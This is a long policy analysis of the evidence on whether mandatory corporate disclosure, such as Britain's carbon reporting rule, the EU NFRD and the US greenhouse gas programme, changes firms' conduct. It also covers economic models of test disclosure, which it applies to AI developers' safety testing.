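An incident is recorded only if a company makes a misleading claim and somebody notices it. Suppose 10% of companies mislead the public in a given year and outsiders catch 39% of them, which gives a recorded rate of 3.9%. If published data then help outsiders catch 50%, the recorded rate rises to 5%, although companies behave as before. The rate could rise to 5% even if companies became more honest, for example if only 8% misled the public and outsiders caught 62.5% of them.

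The same increase could also mean that companies forced to report made more misleading claims. To test this, Akyildirim and colleagues looked at where the increase occurred, reasoning that extra deception should be concentrated where few people are watching and extra detection where many are. The increase was concentrated among large companies and those that financial analysts followed, and was greater in countries with effective governments, active campaign groups and a free press. Government mandates had a clear effect, but stock exchange mandates had no clear effect. Share prices also fell further after an incident once disclosure was compulsory, which suggests that investors found the accusations more credible.

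This pattern suggests that outsiders detected more misleading claims, but it does not rule out that companies also made more of them. Large, closely watched companies have the most to gain from a green image, and a longer report contains more claims that can turn out to be misleading. Incidents rose even on topics that a new mandate did not cover. The researchers attribute this to wider scrutiny, but it also means that checks against the newly required data do not explain the whole increase. Similarly, a rise in exposed misstatements after the AI transparency laws would not by itself show that developers had become less honest.

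### Whether companies began measuring because of the rules

The studies of report text cover only what companies disclose to outsiders. A steelmaker that publishes its first carbon report may have metered its furnaces for years to control fuel costs, and some of the 987 French companies that never filed may have calculated their emissions without publishing the results. A presentation published by ECMI, a research institute on capital markets, distinguishes a rule's effect on what firms know about themselves from its effect on what outsiders know.

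These studies also mostly cover companies that had reported before. All ten of Collevecchio's companies had been subject to the NFRD, and Wagner's had already published emissions data. Companies new to reporting would be a better test, but the EU exempted most of them before their first CSRD reports were due.

Revised figures are the best sign so far that the rules affected measurement. Großkopf and colleagues found that more companies mentioned revising earlier figures in their second CSRD reports, especially for emissions, and that most revisions reflected updated calculation methods. Müller told Trellis that standardised data and the CSRD's requirement for limited assurance, a light outside check, had prompted many companies to revise their numbers. But general accounting guidelines for emissions were changing at the same time. Großkopf and colleagues identified revisions by searching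 for words such as "restate" and "recalculate", and such a search cannot show whether a company installed a new meter or changed a formula in a spreadsheet.

Evidence from inside companies, such as the date when a company bought its meters or first calculated its emissions, would be more conclusive. Regulators could ask companies to include some of this evidence in their reports. The French law already requires companies to name the sources and documents behind their figures, but only 35% of the reports that Bourveau and colleagues examined did so.

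## Whether British and European firms changed their conduct

After Britain made listed companies publish their carbon emissions in 2013, those companies' direct emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, but the gap closed within a few years. Evidence on the EU's broader Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) is more mixed, and the largest estimate of its effect is the easiest to attribute to other causes.

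### Britain's carbon reporting rule

Since October 2013, British companies listed on the main market of the London Stock Exchange, or on certain foreign exchanges, have had to state their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. They must also give a ratio, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per million pounds of sales, and explain how they calculated the figures. The rule does not require them to emit less. The Financial Reporting Council enforces the rule, and directors who recklessly break it can be fined.

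Companies in Britain complied far more often than those in France. According to Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, about 98% of the companies covered were reporting their emissions by the end of 2016. Their figures also became easier to compare. In 2012, the consumer goods maker Unilever and the supermarket chain Tesco used different measures. One gave its total reduction since 2008 and the other gave yearly percentage changes, so a reader could not tell which emitted less. A year later, both published their total emissions and their emissions ratios.

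Researchers can study the British rule unusually well because large industrial plants already reported their direct emissions under the EU's emissions trading system, which requires a permit for every tonne they emit. Independent verifiers check those figures, and the EU publishes them plant by plant. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) adds them up for each company. The plants measured their emissions the same way before and after the rule, so a company could not produce a fall in this data by rewording its annual report.

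The rule also revealed little new about these companies. Anyone could already have worked out a company's direct emissions in Europe by matching each plant with its owner. The study therefore comes close to testing the effect of publication alone among firms that already measured their emissions.

Downar and colleagues compared 24 British companies with about 100 listed companies from 11 other EU countries, from 2009 to 2018. Most were manufacturers, and together they owned 729 plants. The researchers left out power stations because Britain also began charging electricity producers extra for their carbon in 2013. They also left out plants that had closed or temporarily stopped operating, because they thought the disclosure rule had probably not caused this.

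The rule lowered the British companies' direct emissions by about 8%, according to a difference-in-differences estimate. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. Emissions fell by 10% to 13% relative to sales or production costs, so the companies had not simply produced less. Companies with many plants, in several industries and countries, made smaller cuts than simpler ones, perhaps because head offices found it harder to get distant managers to act.

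Gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly, but this does not establish that the cuts cost the companies nothing. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between the companies and their national economies, British margins had fallen by 3 percentage points relative to the others. After the adjustments, the estimated fall was 1.5 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

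The gap in emissions opened in the first year of reporting, lasted for two years and then closed. British companies may have let their emissions rise again, or the other European companies may have caught up. If the others caught up, the rule would have brought forward cuts that companies were going to make anyway. Earlier cuts still reduce total emissions, but by much less than a permanent 8% reduction would.

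### Why the estimate fell from 18% to 8%

Earlier drafts from the same project gave much larger estimates. *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2019) put the fall at about 18%, and *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020) put it at 14% to 18%. Both described the effect as permanent.

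| Version | Plants | Years | Comparison companies | Estimated fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | 533 | 2008–2016 | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU and unlisted British ones | About 18% | Permanent |
| 2020 draft | 676 | 2009–2017 | Mostly listed companies elsewhere in the EU | 14–18% | Permanent |
| 2021 article | 729 | 2009–2018 | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | About 8% | About two years |

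The published article does not explain the drop. Changes in the statistical adjustments probably account for little of it. In the 2021 article, the estimate is still only about 9% without any adjustment for the companies' finances or national economies. In the 2020 draft, removing the adjustments for yearly shocks to each industry and country barely changed the plant-level result.

The choice of companies and years probably mattered more. Each version's data ended a year later than the last, and the 2021 article found no lasting gap in the later years. One extra year cannot explain the whole drop, though, because the 2020 draft found significant reductions in some of the same years where the article found none. The number of British companies also rose from 22 to 24, and in a group that small, two more companies can noticeably change the average.

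The choice of comparison group affected the 2019 result too. When Downar and colleagues used only listed companies from other countries, they estimated a fall of about 16% among British companies that had never published their emissions, but found no significant fall among those that had already done so voluntarily.

Plant closures make an even larger difference. When Downar and colleagues included temporarily closed plants in the 2021 analysis, the estimates rose to between 17% and 19%. When they also included permanently closed plants, the estimates reached 24% to 26%. A company that closes its dirtiest factory because of the figure in its annual report has changed its conduct, but the main estimate excludes such closures. A factory may also close because demand for steel is weak. Since the data cannot be used to separate the two cases, leaving closures out is the more cautious choice.

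The effect could be smaller than 8%, however. British and other European companies' emissions had moved together most closely in the three years before the rule, and when the researchers dropped the earlier years, the estimates ranged from about 5% to 10%.

### Purchased electricity and pressure from investors

Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) studied the same rule with a larger sample of 163 British companies and 356 from other European countries, between 2009 and 2016. They used emissions figures that the companies had reported themselves, many of them to CDP, a non-profit that surveys companies about climate change. In the 2021 revision of their paper, they estimated that the rule cut emissions by about 16%, twice the figure in the Downar article.

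Most of the disagreement disappears once direct emissions are separated from purchased energy. In an earlier draft, which put the total fall at 14.8%, Jouvenot and Krueger gave separate estimates for each scope:

| Emissions | Required by the rule? | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 (direct) | Yes | 7.7% |
| Scope 2 (purchased energy) | Yes | 18.9% |
| Scope 3 (rest of the value chain) | No | None found |

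Two teams studying different companies with different data therefore reached almost the same figure for direct emissions. The larger total comes from purchased energy, and that part is harder to attribute to the reporting rule. Britain's extra carbon charge gave power stations a reason to burn less coal from 2013, the year the reporting rule began. When power stations burn less coal, the Scope 2 emissions of every company that buys their electricity fall.

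Suppose a British factory buys 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and generating each one emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide. The factory reports 5,000 tonnes. If its power stations then cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by a fifth, it reports 4,000 tonnes, although it uses the same amount of electricity. If the power stations supplying a similar factory in Spain make no such cut, a researcher comparing the two factories by difference-in-differences would attribute the fall to the British reporting rule.

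Jouvenot and Krueger treat the lack of change in Scope 3 emissions, which companies did not have to report, as a sign that the rule caused the cuts. But cleaner British electricity would produce much the same pattern. Direct emissions are a better test, but a company can lower its Scope 1 emissions by closing its own boiler and buying heat from a neighbour, without necessarily helping the climate.

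All the companies in Jouvenot and Krueger's sample had reported emissions for 2010, before the rule required it. Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, likewise found that British companies that had voluntarily disclosed their emissions reduced them after reporting became compulsory. This conflicts with the weaker result for volunteers in the 2019 Downar draft. Grewal used self-reported figures, while the Downar team used verified ones, but the samples also differed.

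Jouvenot and Krueger argue that investors helped bring about the cuts. When British companies published their first compulsory figures, shares in companies with high emissions for their industry did about 2.5% worse over three days than shares in those with low emissions. The companies reported their profits at the same time, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for unexpectedly good or bad results. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, also reduced their holdings in high-emitting companies by about 4 percentage points relative to low-emitting ones. The researchers found neither pattern among companies in the other countries.

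Investors evidently noticed the figures, but their reaction cannot have caused the earliest cuts, because emissions fell in the first year the reports covered, before anyone outside the companies had read one. If investors influenced those cuts, managers must have acted on how they expected investors to react. Managers had time to consider this, because the government had announced the rule in March 2012. Journalists and campaigners may also have contributed, since climate issues made up a larger share of the controversies recorded about high-emitting British companies after the rule.

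American mining companies also have to repeat public information in a more prominent place. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. They already had to report these to the federal mine safety agency, and the information was already public. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) found that the covered companies' mines nevertheless became safer, according to Downar and colleagues.

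The mine rule makes it less likely that the British result was due to coincidental timing or another climate policy. In both cases, anyone who searched could already find the information, but managers seem to have cared more once it appeared in a document that investors read and directors approve.

### Whether the NFRD made companies act

The NFRD required much less precise information than the British rule but covered a much wider range of topics. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the directive increased their social responsibility activity, starting before it took effect in 2017. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously done and reported little.

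A clothing company that must soon describe how it deals with child labour at its suppliers has reason to adopt a policy before the first report is due. Companies that already have a policy have less reason to act.

"Activity" is hard to measure. Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* reports that research on the directive, including the Fiechter study, had mostly looked at reporting practices or outside ratings of companies' responsibility. A company's rating can rise because it reports more, even if its conduct stays the same. Suppose a rating agency gives one point for each of ten policies it can find on a company's website. The clothing company has six of them but has published only three, so it scores 3. When the directive leads it to publish the other three, its score doubles to 6, although nothing has changed in its factories or at its suppliers.

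Companies that had reported least were the most likely to score higher simply by publishing more, and Fiechter and colleagues found the largest increases among them. An early rise in scores could have the same cause, since companies can start publishing before they have to. Fiechter and colleagues tried to address this by also examining new initiatives and improvements in how companies organised their work on social responsibility. They concluded that the increases reflected more than attempts to look better. A new programme is stronger evidence of changed conduct than a higher score, provided that researchers can date it from something other than the company's own publicity.

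de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed 358 European companies and 470 American ones from 2009 to 2020. The European companies' performance rose gradually throughout, with no jump after the directive passed in 2014 or took effect in 2017. They improved no more than the American companies did.

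The main difference between the two studies may be their treatment of British companies. These made up almost a third of the European companies in the Fiechter study, but de Villiers and colleagues left them out because other British laws, including the Modern Slavery Act of 2015, took effect at around the same time. When they added British companies to their data, they did find an improvement in social performance, though only by a lenient statistical standard. They conclude that British law probably explains the earlier result.

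That explanation would still leave a role for disclosure, because the Modern Slavery Act itself requires large companies to publish what they are doing about slavery in their supply chains. If the Act was responsible, a narrow reporting duty worked where the broad European one did not.

The studies also cover different periods. Fiechter and colleagues mainly studied the years between the directive's adoption and its start, and included only one year of compulsory reporting. A comparison of conduct before and after 2017 could miss any early improvements, because they would fall in the "before" period. But de Villiers and colleagues also looked for a jump after 2014 and found none.

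The two teams agree more about environmental performance than their conclusions suggest. According to de Villiers and colleagues, the Fiechter study found an improvement in social performance but not in environmental performance.

### Emissions, waste and water under the NFRD

Ernst used quantities that can in principle be measured (tonnes of greenhouse gases, tonnes of waste and cubic metres of water) rather than general ratings. The study used data from 2010 to 2021 to compare EU companies covered by the directive with American companies that operate only in the United States.

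Using the main method, Ernst estimated that the directive cut the covered companies' greenhouse gas emissions by 22%. Ernst gives a range of 14% to 22%, but the lower figure covers only Scope 1 emissions, and the corresponding estimate for total emissions is about 17%. Waste fell by 11% to 21%, depending on the method. Ernst found no reliable change in water use.

A fall of 22% would be surprisingly large for a directive that let companies choose their own indicators and go without a policy if they explained why. It is more than double the estimate for the stricter British rule. There are several reasons to doubt the 22% figure.

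Total emissions did not fall significantly in energy, materials or utilities, the three sectors that emit the most per company, but they fell by about 22% among financial companies and 25% in health care. The average financial company in the data was responsible for about 355,000 tonnes a year, and the average materials company for almost 14 million. A 1% cut at the average materials company would therefore save nearly 140,000 tonnes a year, more than the roughly 78,000 saved by a 22% cut at the average financial company.

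The reductions in finance and health care were also mainly in suppliers' emissions. Companies and data providers often estimate these instead of measuring them, so a recorded fall does not necessarily mean that suppliers emitted less. Ernst's breakdown by scope also seems unreliable, because it attributes only 4% of utilities' emissions to their own operations. Many utilities burn coal or gas to make electricity, so the true share should be far higher.

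The figures came from Trucost, a database owned by the financial data company S&P Global. Trucost uses a company's published emissions figure if there is one and otherwise estimates emissions with a model. A disclosure mandate therefore replaces some estimates with published figures. Suppose the model puts an insurer's emissions at 50,000 tonnes, and the insurer then publishes its own figure of 40,000. The database records a 20% fall in the year that reporting starts, even if the insurer's emissions have been 40,000 tonnes all along. Ernst adjusts for the average difference between published and estimated figures, but the difference may vary between companies.

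American companies may be a poor guide to what European ones would have done without the NFRD. The EU had other climate policies over the same years, including its emissions trading system. Ernst allows for trends in each industry, but the only adjustment for national conditions is the price of imported crude oil. So the European figures could have fallen relative to the American ones without any company responding to the directive.

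Two of Ernst's additional tests make this more likely. American companies with at least one subsidiary in the EU cut their emissions by about 19% relative to purely domestic ones. Ernst takes this as evidence that European rules influence companies abroad. But the directive covered at most part of each of these companies, and the estimated effect is almost as large as for companies it covered in full. Companies with foreign subsidiaries are also much larger, and although Ernst adjusts for size, they may have cut emissions for other reasons.

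The other test used companies in Japan and Switzerland, where the directive did not apply. Their emissions also fell relative to American companies' after 2016. Ernst attributes this to policies in those countries, because their companies' emissions had already been following a different trend. The American companies may also have been unusual, in which case companies in almost any other country would seem to have improved.

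### The size of effect the evidence supports

The best-supported estimate is that Britain's carbon rule cut direct emissions by roughly 5% to 10% for about two years. It rests on verified figures, a comparison with companies under the same emissions trading system, and a second study that reached a similar result from different data. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions at American plants fell 7.9% after the figures became public. The British companies in the 2021 article emitted about 800,000 tonnes a year on average, so an 8% cut for a company with average emissions would be 64,000 tonnes a year.

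The estimates of 14% to 18% deserve less weight. Downar and colleagues replaced two of them in a later analysis, and cleaner electricity may have inflated the others. Even the 8% comes from only 24 companies. The 2013 law also required new reporting on human rights, diversity and wider environmental matters, and Downar and colleagues acknowledge that the additional environmental reporting may have contributed to the cuts.

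The evidence does not support any particular figure for the NFRD's effect. Some companies that had done little probably adopted new policies or programmes, but there is no convincing sign that the directive reduced pollution in the industries that pollute most. The British carbon rule suggests that De Villiers and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the NFRD's failure that disclosure mandates are unlikely to improve conduct anywhere. They note that the NFRD had no specific guidelines on what to publish, no effective requirement for outside checks and relatively weak penalties, whereas the carbon rule told companies which figures to publish and where.

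The British companies and the American mines were already measuring what they had to publish. Their response is evidence that publishing a number prominently and in a comparable form can lead managers to improve it. We cannot infer from it whether a duty to publish makes firms start measuring, which matters more for AI developers, who still choose many of their own tests. A law that lets developers decide what to measure and how to describe it is more like the NFRD than the British carbon rule.

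## How publication changes emissions, and how firms move them to plants that need not report

In 2010 the United States made thousands of industrial plants start measuring their greenhouse gas emissions, but the federal government did not publish the figures until January 2012. That gap lets researchers separate the effect of measurement from the effect of publication. Emissions fell by about 8% after publication, and there is no clear sign that they fell while the figures stayed private. Some electricity companies, however, shifted emissions to small plants that did not have to report.

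### The US reporting programme

Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, plants must measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the data. Most plants come under the rule if they emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about as much as the energy use of 2,200 homes. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

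EPA also prescribes how plants measure their emissions. A small boiler's emissions can be calculated by multiplying the fuel it burns by a standard factor, while larger units may need equipment that monitors emissions continuously and costs $25,000 to $75,000. Plants certify their own figures, and EPA checks them electronically and asks the plants about anything unusual. EPA could fine a plant up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but it had never taken enforcement action under the programme when Tomar studied it.

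The published data often include figures for individual boilers and furnaces. In the first year they covered more than 6,200 plants, which produced roughly half of all US emissions.

The programme was still law in late 2026, but in September 2025 EPA had proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of emission source, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The proposal would also suspend most of the remaining reporting, by oil and gas operations, until 2034. EPA has not made the proposal final, but it has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027, according to a notice from EPA (2026).

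About 8,200 large emitters have to report under EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Many businesses asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme. They use the data to comply with foreign laws and to show that American production has a low carbon intensity, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. New York has adopted its own reporting rule, partly to protect against a federal repeal.

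### Emissions after publication

Tomar compared American plants with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013. Large Canadian plants had been disclosing their emissions since 2004, so nothing changed for them when the American figures came out. The two economies also move together and share oil and gas pipelines. Tomar left out power stations, which faced many other rules, and plants in California, which regulates pollution more strictly than other states. Tomar compared plants in the same industry and year, and adjusted for regional gas prices because cheap shale gas could have led American plants to burn less oil.

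After publication, emissions at the American plants fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Emissions in the two groups had moved together from 2010 to 2011, then diverged in 2012 and further in 2013. The match between the groups was imperfect because American plants made up 90% of the sample and emitted about half as much per plant as the Canadian ones, and many industries had no Canadian plants.

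The plants do not seem to have cut emissions simply by producing less. Tomar had no production figures for individual plants and used other pollutants as a stand-in for output. For example, a paper mill that treats wood chips with chemicals releases volatile organic compounds roughly in proportion to the pulp it makes, however efficiently it burns fuel. Carbon dioxide fell by about 7% relative to such pollutants, but this result was not statistically significant once Tomar included every adjustment.

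There is also little sign that companies moved production abroad. The largest cuts came in industries such as cement and glass, whose heavy or fragile products are hard to ship. Companies with American plants increased their capital spending by 2.5% of their assets relative to those with Canadian plants, which suggests that some bought new equipment.

The American plants in the sample emitted 690 million tonnes in 2010. A 7.9% cut in that total would be about 55 million tonnes a year, worth $2.7 billion at the Obama administration's figure of $50 in climate damage per tonne. The actual tonnage could be quite different, because the 7.9% estimate gives small plants as much weight as large ones. EPA had estimated that the programme would cost $132 million in the first year and $89 million a year after that.

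### Measurement without publication

| Years | Did most plants have to measure? | Could the public see the figures? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | No | No |
| 2010–2011 | Yes | No |
| 2012–2013 | Yes | Yes |

If measuring emissions is enough to change what a plant does, American emissions should have started to fall relative to Canadian ones in 2010, as managers discovered waste they had not known about. The fall should have started in 2012 if plants change only once their emissions are published.

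To test this, Tomar needed emissions figures from before 2010, when most plants were not measuring carbon dioxide. But they had been reporting carbon monoxide, a toxic gas, since 2008. Burning the same fuel in the same way gives off the two gases in roughly constant proportions. Suppose a boiler emits one tonne of carbon monoxide for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it reported 30 tonnes of carbon monoxide in 2008, it probably emitted about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Tomar worked out the proportions for many kinds of equipment from 2014 data, which included both gases, and applied them to the earlier years. The method is rough. It explained 42% of the variation in actual emissions when Tomar tested it on data not used to build it.

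On these estimates, emissions fell by 11.2% after publication but did not change significantly when measurement began (95% confidence interval: a fall of 3.1% to a rise of 11%). In a 2021 draft, Tomar interpreted the latter result as uncertainty, not as proof that measurement had no effect. The abstract of the 2023 article is a little firmer, concluding that measurement alone ["seems not to reduce emissions"](S12).

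Taken at face value, the interval rules out a measurement effect as large as the fall that followed publication, but errors in the reconstructed figures make the interval less reliable. For example, if a plant installed a device to remove carbon monoxide, the method would show a fall in carbon dioxide that never happened.

Tomar ran two more tests. In the first, companies that already reported voluntarily to CDP, the climate survey organisation, cut their emissions after the programme's data came out but not before. These companies had been measuring their total emissions for years, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when a firm first starts to measure. The second, more useful test looked at the plants that emitted the most relative to their output in 2010 and so had the most room to improve. They did not make significantly larger cuts in 2011, when only they and EPA knew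 their figures.

Measurement also had little time to affect emissions. Plants had their first full year of figures only in early 2011, about a year before publication. If a manager noticed a wasteful boiler that spring and replaced it in 2012, the cut would look like a response to publication. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that measurement leads to quick cuts, but it cannot rule out slow ones.

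Managers had also known since 2009 that the figures would become public. Expecting publication does not seem to have been enough to make them act, although it apparently was for British companies.

### How plants used each other's figures

When the government publishes plants' emissions, a manager who has already measured their own plant's emissions learns only about rivals. Tomar calls the resulting comparison benchmarking. The manager of a cement plant may know roughly how much cement a nearby rival makes, because they sell to the same builders. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per tonne of cement. If the rival emits 20% less for the same output, the manager's own plant probably has something worth fixing.

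The best evidence for benchmarking comes from the delay in publication. During 2012, managers could see their rivals' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Tomar ranked each plant's emissions relative to output against those of other plants in the same industry and state. Plants that ranked badly on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, while the 2011 ranking did not help predict the cuts. If inefficient plants had been catching up anyway, the more recent ranking should have predicted the cuts better.

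Other results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The spread of emissions among American plants in the same industry narrowed by 20% to 31% relative to Canada. Plants whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than the rest. But that result depends on a dataset that identified companies correctly only 60% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant in a smaller, more accurate dataset.

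Benchmarking may also explain why the firms in Grewal's British study that already disclosed their emissions voluntarily cut them after the 2013 rule, which forced their rivals to publish for the first time. The emissions ranking of a volunteer's industry helped predict how much the volunteer cut. The effects were stronger among firms that saw climate change as a risk to their reputation or expected more regulation. A mandate can therefore change the conduct of firms that would have published anyway. Comparing volunteers with newly compelled firms would miss this effect.

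### Pressure from lawmakers

A manager who discovers that a plant emits more than its rivals still needs a reason to cut its emissions. Lower fuel bills are one reason, and Tomar's results suggest that fear of future laws was another. Congress had funded the programme mainly to prepare for possible climate rules, including a price on emissions, although such a price had become less likely by the time reporting began.

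After publication, plants in states whose senators had voted more often for climate bills cut their emissions by about 5% more than other plants. These states may differ in other ways, such as how much local customers care about the climate. But Tomar also followed changes within the same state over time, as senators lost their seats or changed their positions. Once the data were public, a 33-percentage-point rise in senators' support for climate bills was associated with 3.9% lower emissions. There was no significant link before publication. The voting records of members of the House of Representatives made no clear difference.

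Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Shares in companies with high emissions did not do significantly worse than others when the data came out. When the EPA first proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the rules for burning fuel, and none came from investors. Most came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive.

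### Shifting emissions to exempt plants

Shareholders seem to have mattered more in the electricity industry, which Tomar left out. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power plants from 2004 to 2018. These plants already had to report environmental data, so the programme mainly made their emissions easier to find and compare.

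Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at the plants that came under the programme, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They fell by 10% at plants owned by listed companies and by 11% at those owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed companies. The researchers attribute the larger falls to pressure from shareholders, or to managers' expectation of it. The reporting plants were also 55% more likely than plants outside the programme to switch to cleaner fuels.

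Companies that owned both large plants and exempt ones below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold also appear to have improved their published figures by moving some production to the exempt plants, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56%. Anyone could still find those plants' emissions, but with more effort.

According to the summary, this partly offsets the fall at the large plants. The size of the offset depends on how much a company emits at each kind of plant. Suppose two invented companies each own one reporting plant and three exempt plants that each emit 15,000 tonnes. For simplicity, this example assumes that total emissions change by the same percentages as emission rates.

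| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant's emissions before the rule | 1,000,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| Change at the reporting plant (−7%) | −70,000 | −7,000 |
| Change at the exempt plants (+25%) | +11,250 | +11,250 |
| Overall change | −58,750 | +4,250 |

The programme's data show a 7% fall for both companies, but Company A's total emissions fell by somewhat less and Company B's rose. Most large power companies are probably more like Company A, because exempt plants are small by definition. The example leaves out the extra electricity that the exempt plants generate, which would raise their emissions further and lower those of the reporting plants.

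Shifting emissions to exempt plants also makes the 7% harder to interpret. If researchers use exempt plants as the comparison group, they count the moved emissions twice. Suppose emission rates fall by 5% at reporting plants and rise by 2% at exempt ones because companies move production between them. A difference-in-differences estimate would put the programme's effect at 7 percentage points, although rates at reporting plants fell by only 5.

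Some of the 7.9% fall in Tomar's study could also reflect shifting, since a plant that moves production to a nearby exempt plant appears in the data to have cut its emissions. Shifting is less likely to explain most of the fall, because emissions fell sharply in industries that cannot easily move production.

Yang and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting could change firms' behaviour on a large scale if it had no thresholds. But thresholds exist to spare small plants the cost of reporting. A narrower remedy would be to require any company with a reporting plant to report on all its plants. This would remove the advantage of moving emissions between them while still exempting small independent producers.

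### Conditions under which publication worked

Four conditions were present where publication reduced emissions. Researchers have tested two of them, the role of peers and outside pressure, fairly directly. The case for the other two rests more on how the successful rules worked.

American plants all reported their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using methods that the EPA prescribed, so a manager could treat a difference between two plants as a difference in emissions rather than in accounting.

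The figures described individual plants, and often individual furnaces, so a cement maker could compare itself with other cement makers. Company-wide totals are less useful for this because they may combine a cement works with a fleet of lorries. Tomar therefore doubted, in *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), that a company-level rule the US financial regulator proposed in 2022 would produce similar cuts through benchmarking, though it might do so through investors.

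Publication could push managers to cut emissions if they thought senators might vote for stricter laws or shareholders might sell, even if neither did. Tomar expected this pressure to be harder to create for greenhouse gases than for toxic pollution, which harms people nearby and so gives them good reason to organise. For example, Tomar cites a 2018 study by Chen, Hung and Wang, which found that listed companies in China cut their sulphur dioxide and wastewater pollution after they had to publish social responsibility reports.

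Some emissions cuts were quick and cheap. At an army arsenal in New York State, engineers fitted a boiler with new controls and sensors in three days and reduced its carbon dioxide emissions by 4%. Burning less fuel also saves money. But when cutting emissions at a plant costs more than moving production to an exempt one, publication gives a company a reason to move production instead.

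## Why a duty to publish results can reduce testing

A law that makes firms publish their test results can lead them to run fewer tests, because a firm that has never looked for a danger has nothing to publish. The American greenhouse gas programme avoided this problem by specifying what plants had to measure and how, but AI developers still choose many of their own tests. Economists have studied firms that choose their own tests since the early 1980s, and their models help show when a disclosure mandate would discourage testing.

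### When silence gives a firm away

Suppose a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses this example to show why saying nothing does not help the seller. If the box held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more, so buyers who hear nothing conclude the box is empty. A seller with any apples does best by announcing the exact number.

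*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) describes a process economists call unravelling. Suppose products' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no firm publishes its score, buyers assume each product scores 50, the average, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. The unpublished scores now average 25, so firms above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5, until only the worst score is unpublished. If AI developers behaved this way, they would publish even their bad results without a law requiring it.

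Unravelling stops early when buyers cannot tell whether a firm has any results. In Golding's model, some tests are inconclusive, and a firm with a bad result can pretend that its test was inconclusive too. In an invented example with 100 firms, 25 have no results. Of the other 75, the 50 that score above 33 publish and 25 stay silent. Those 25 average about 17, while the firms without results average 50, so silent products average about 33 overall. A firm that scored 20 therefore does better by staying silent. When more firms lack results, the others can hide more bad ones.

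Buyers may also be too trusting. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) notes that unravelling requires buyers to pay attention, understand what firms publish and draw the right conclusion from silence. Restaurants, for example, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until a law required it. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people shared private information when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that the people they dealt with were not suspicious enough of silence.

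The pressure on AI developers to publish probably varies by test. Several large developers publish results on biological weapons, so a system card that left the subject out would look suspicious. Few readers would notice if a system card omitted a risk that no developer had written about, so a developer that studied such a risk could easily keep a bad result to itself.

### How a mandate lowers the value of a test

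In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse firms that decide whether to test their products and then, if the law allows a choice, whether to publish the results. Each firm's product causes its buyers some amount of harm, h. The firm does not know h at first but can learn it by paying k for a test. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether the firm has tested it. They pay less for a product that they expect to harm them.

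Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Buyers realise this, so they treat silence as a sign of above-average risk. They do not assume the worst, because some silent firms have never tested.

Under a mandate, a firm that has tested must publish whatever it found. In the model, the government can discover hidden results, for instance by making employees testify under oath. Silence then means only that a firm has not tested, so buyers assume average risk. The mandate therefore makes testing less attractive, because a firm can no longer hide a bad result and no longer arouses suspicion by not testing.

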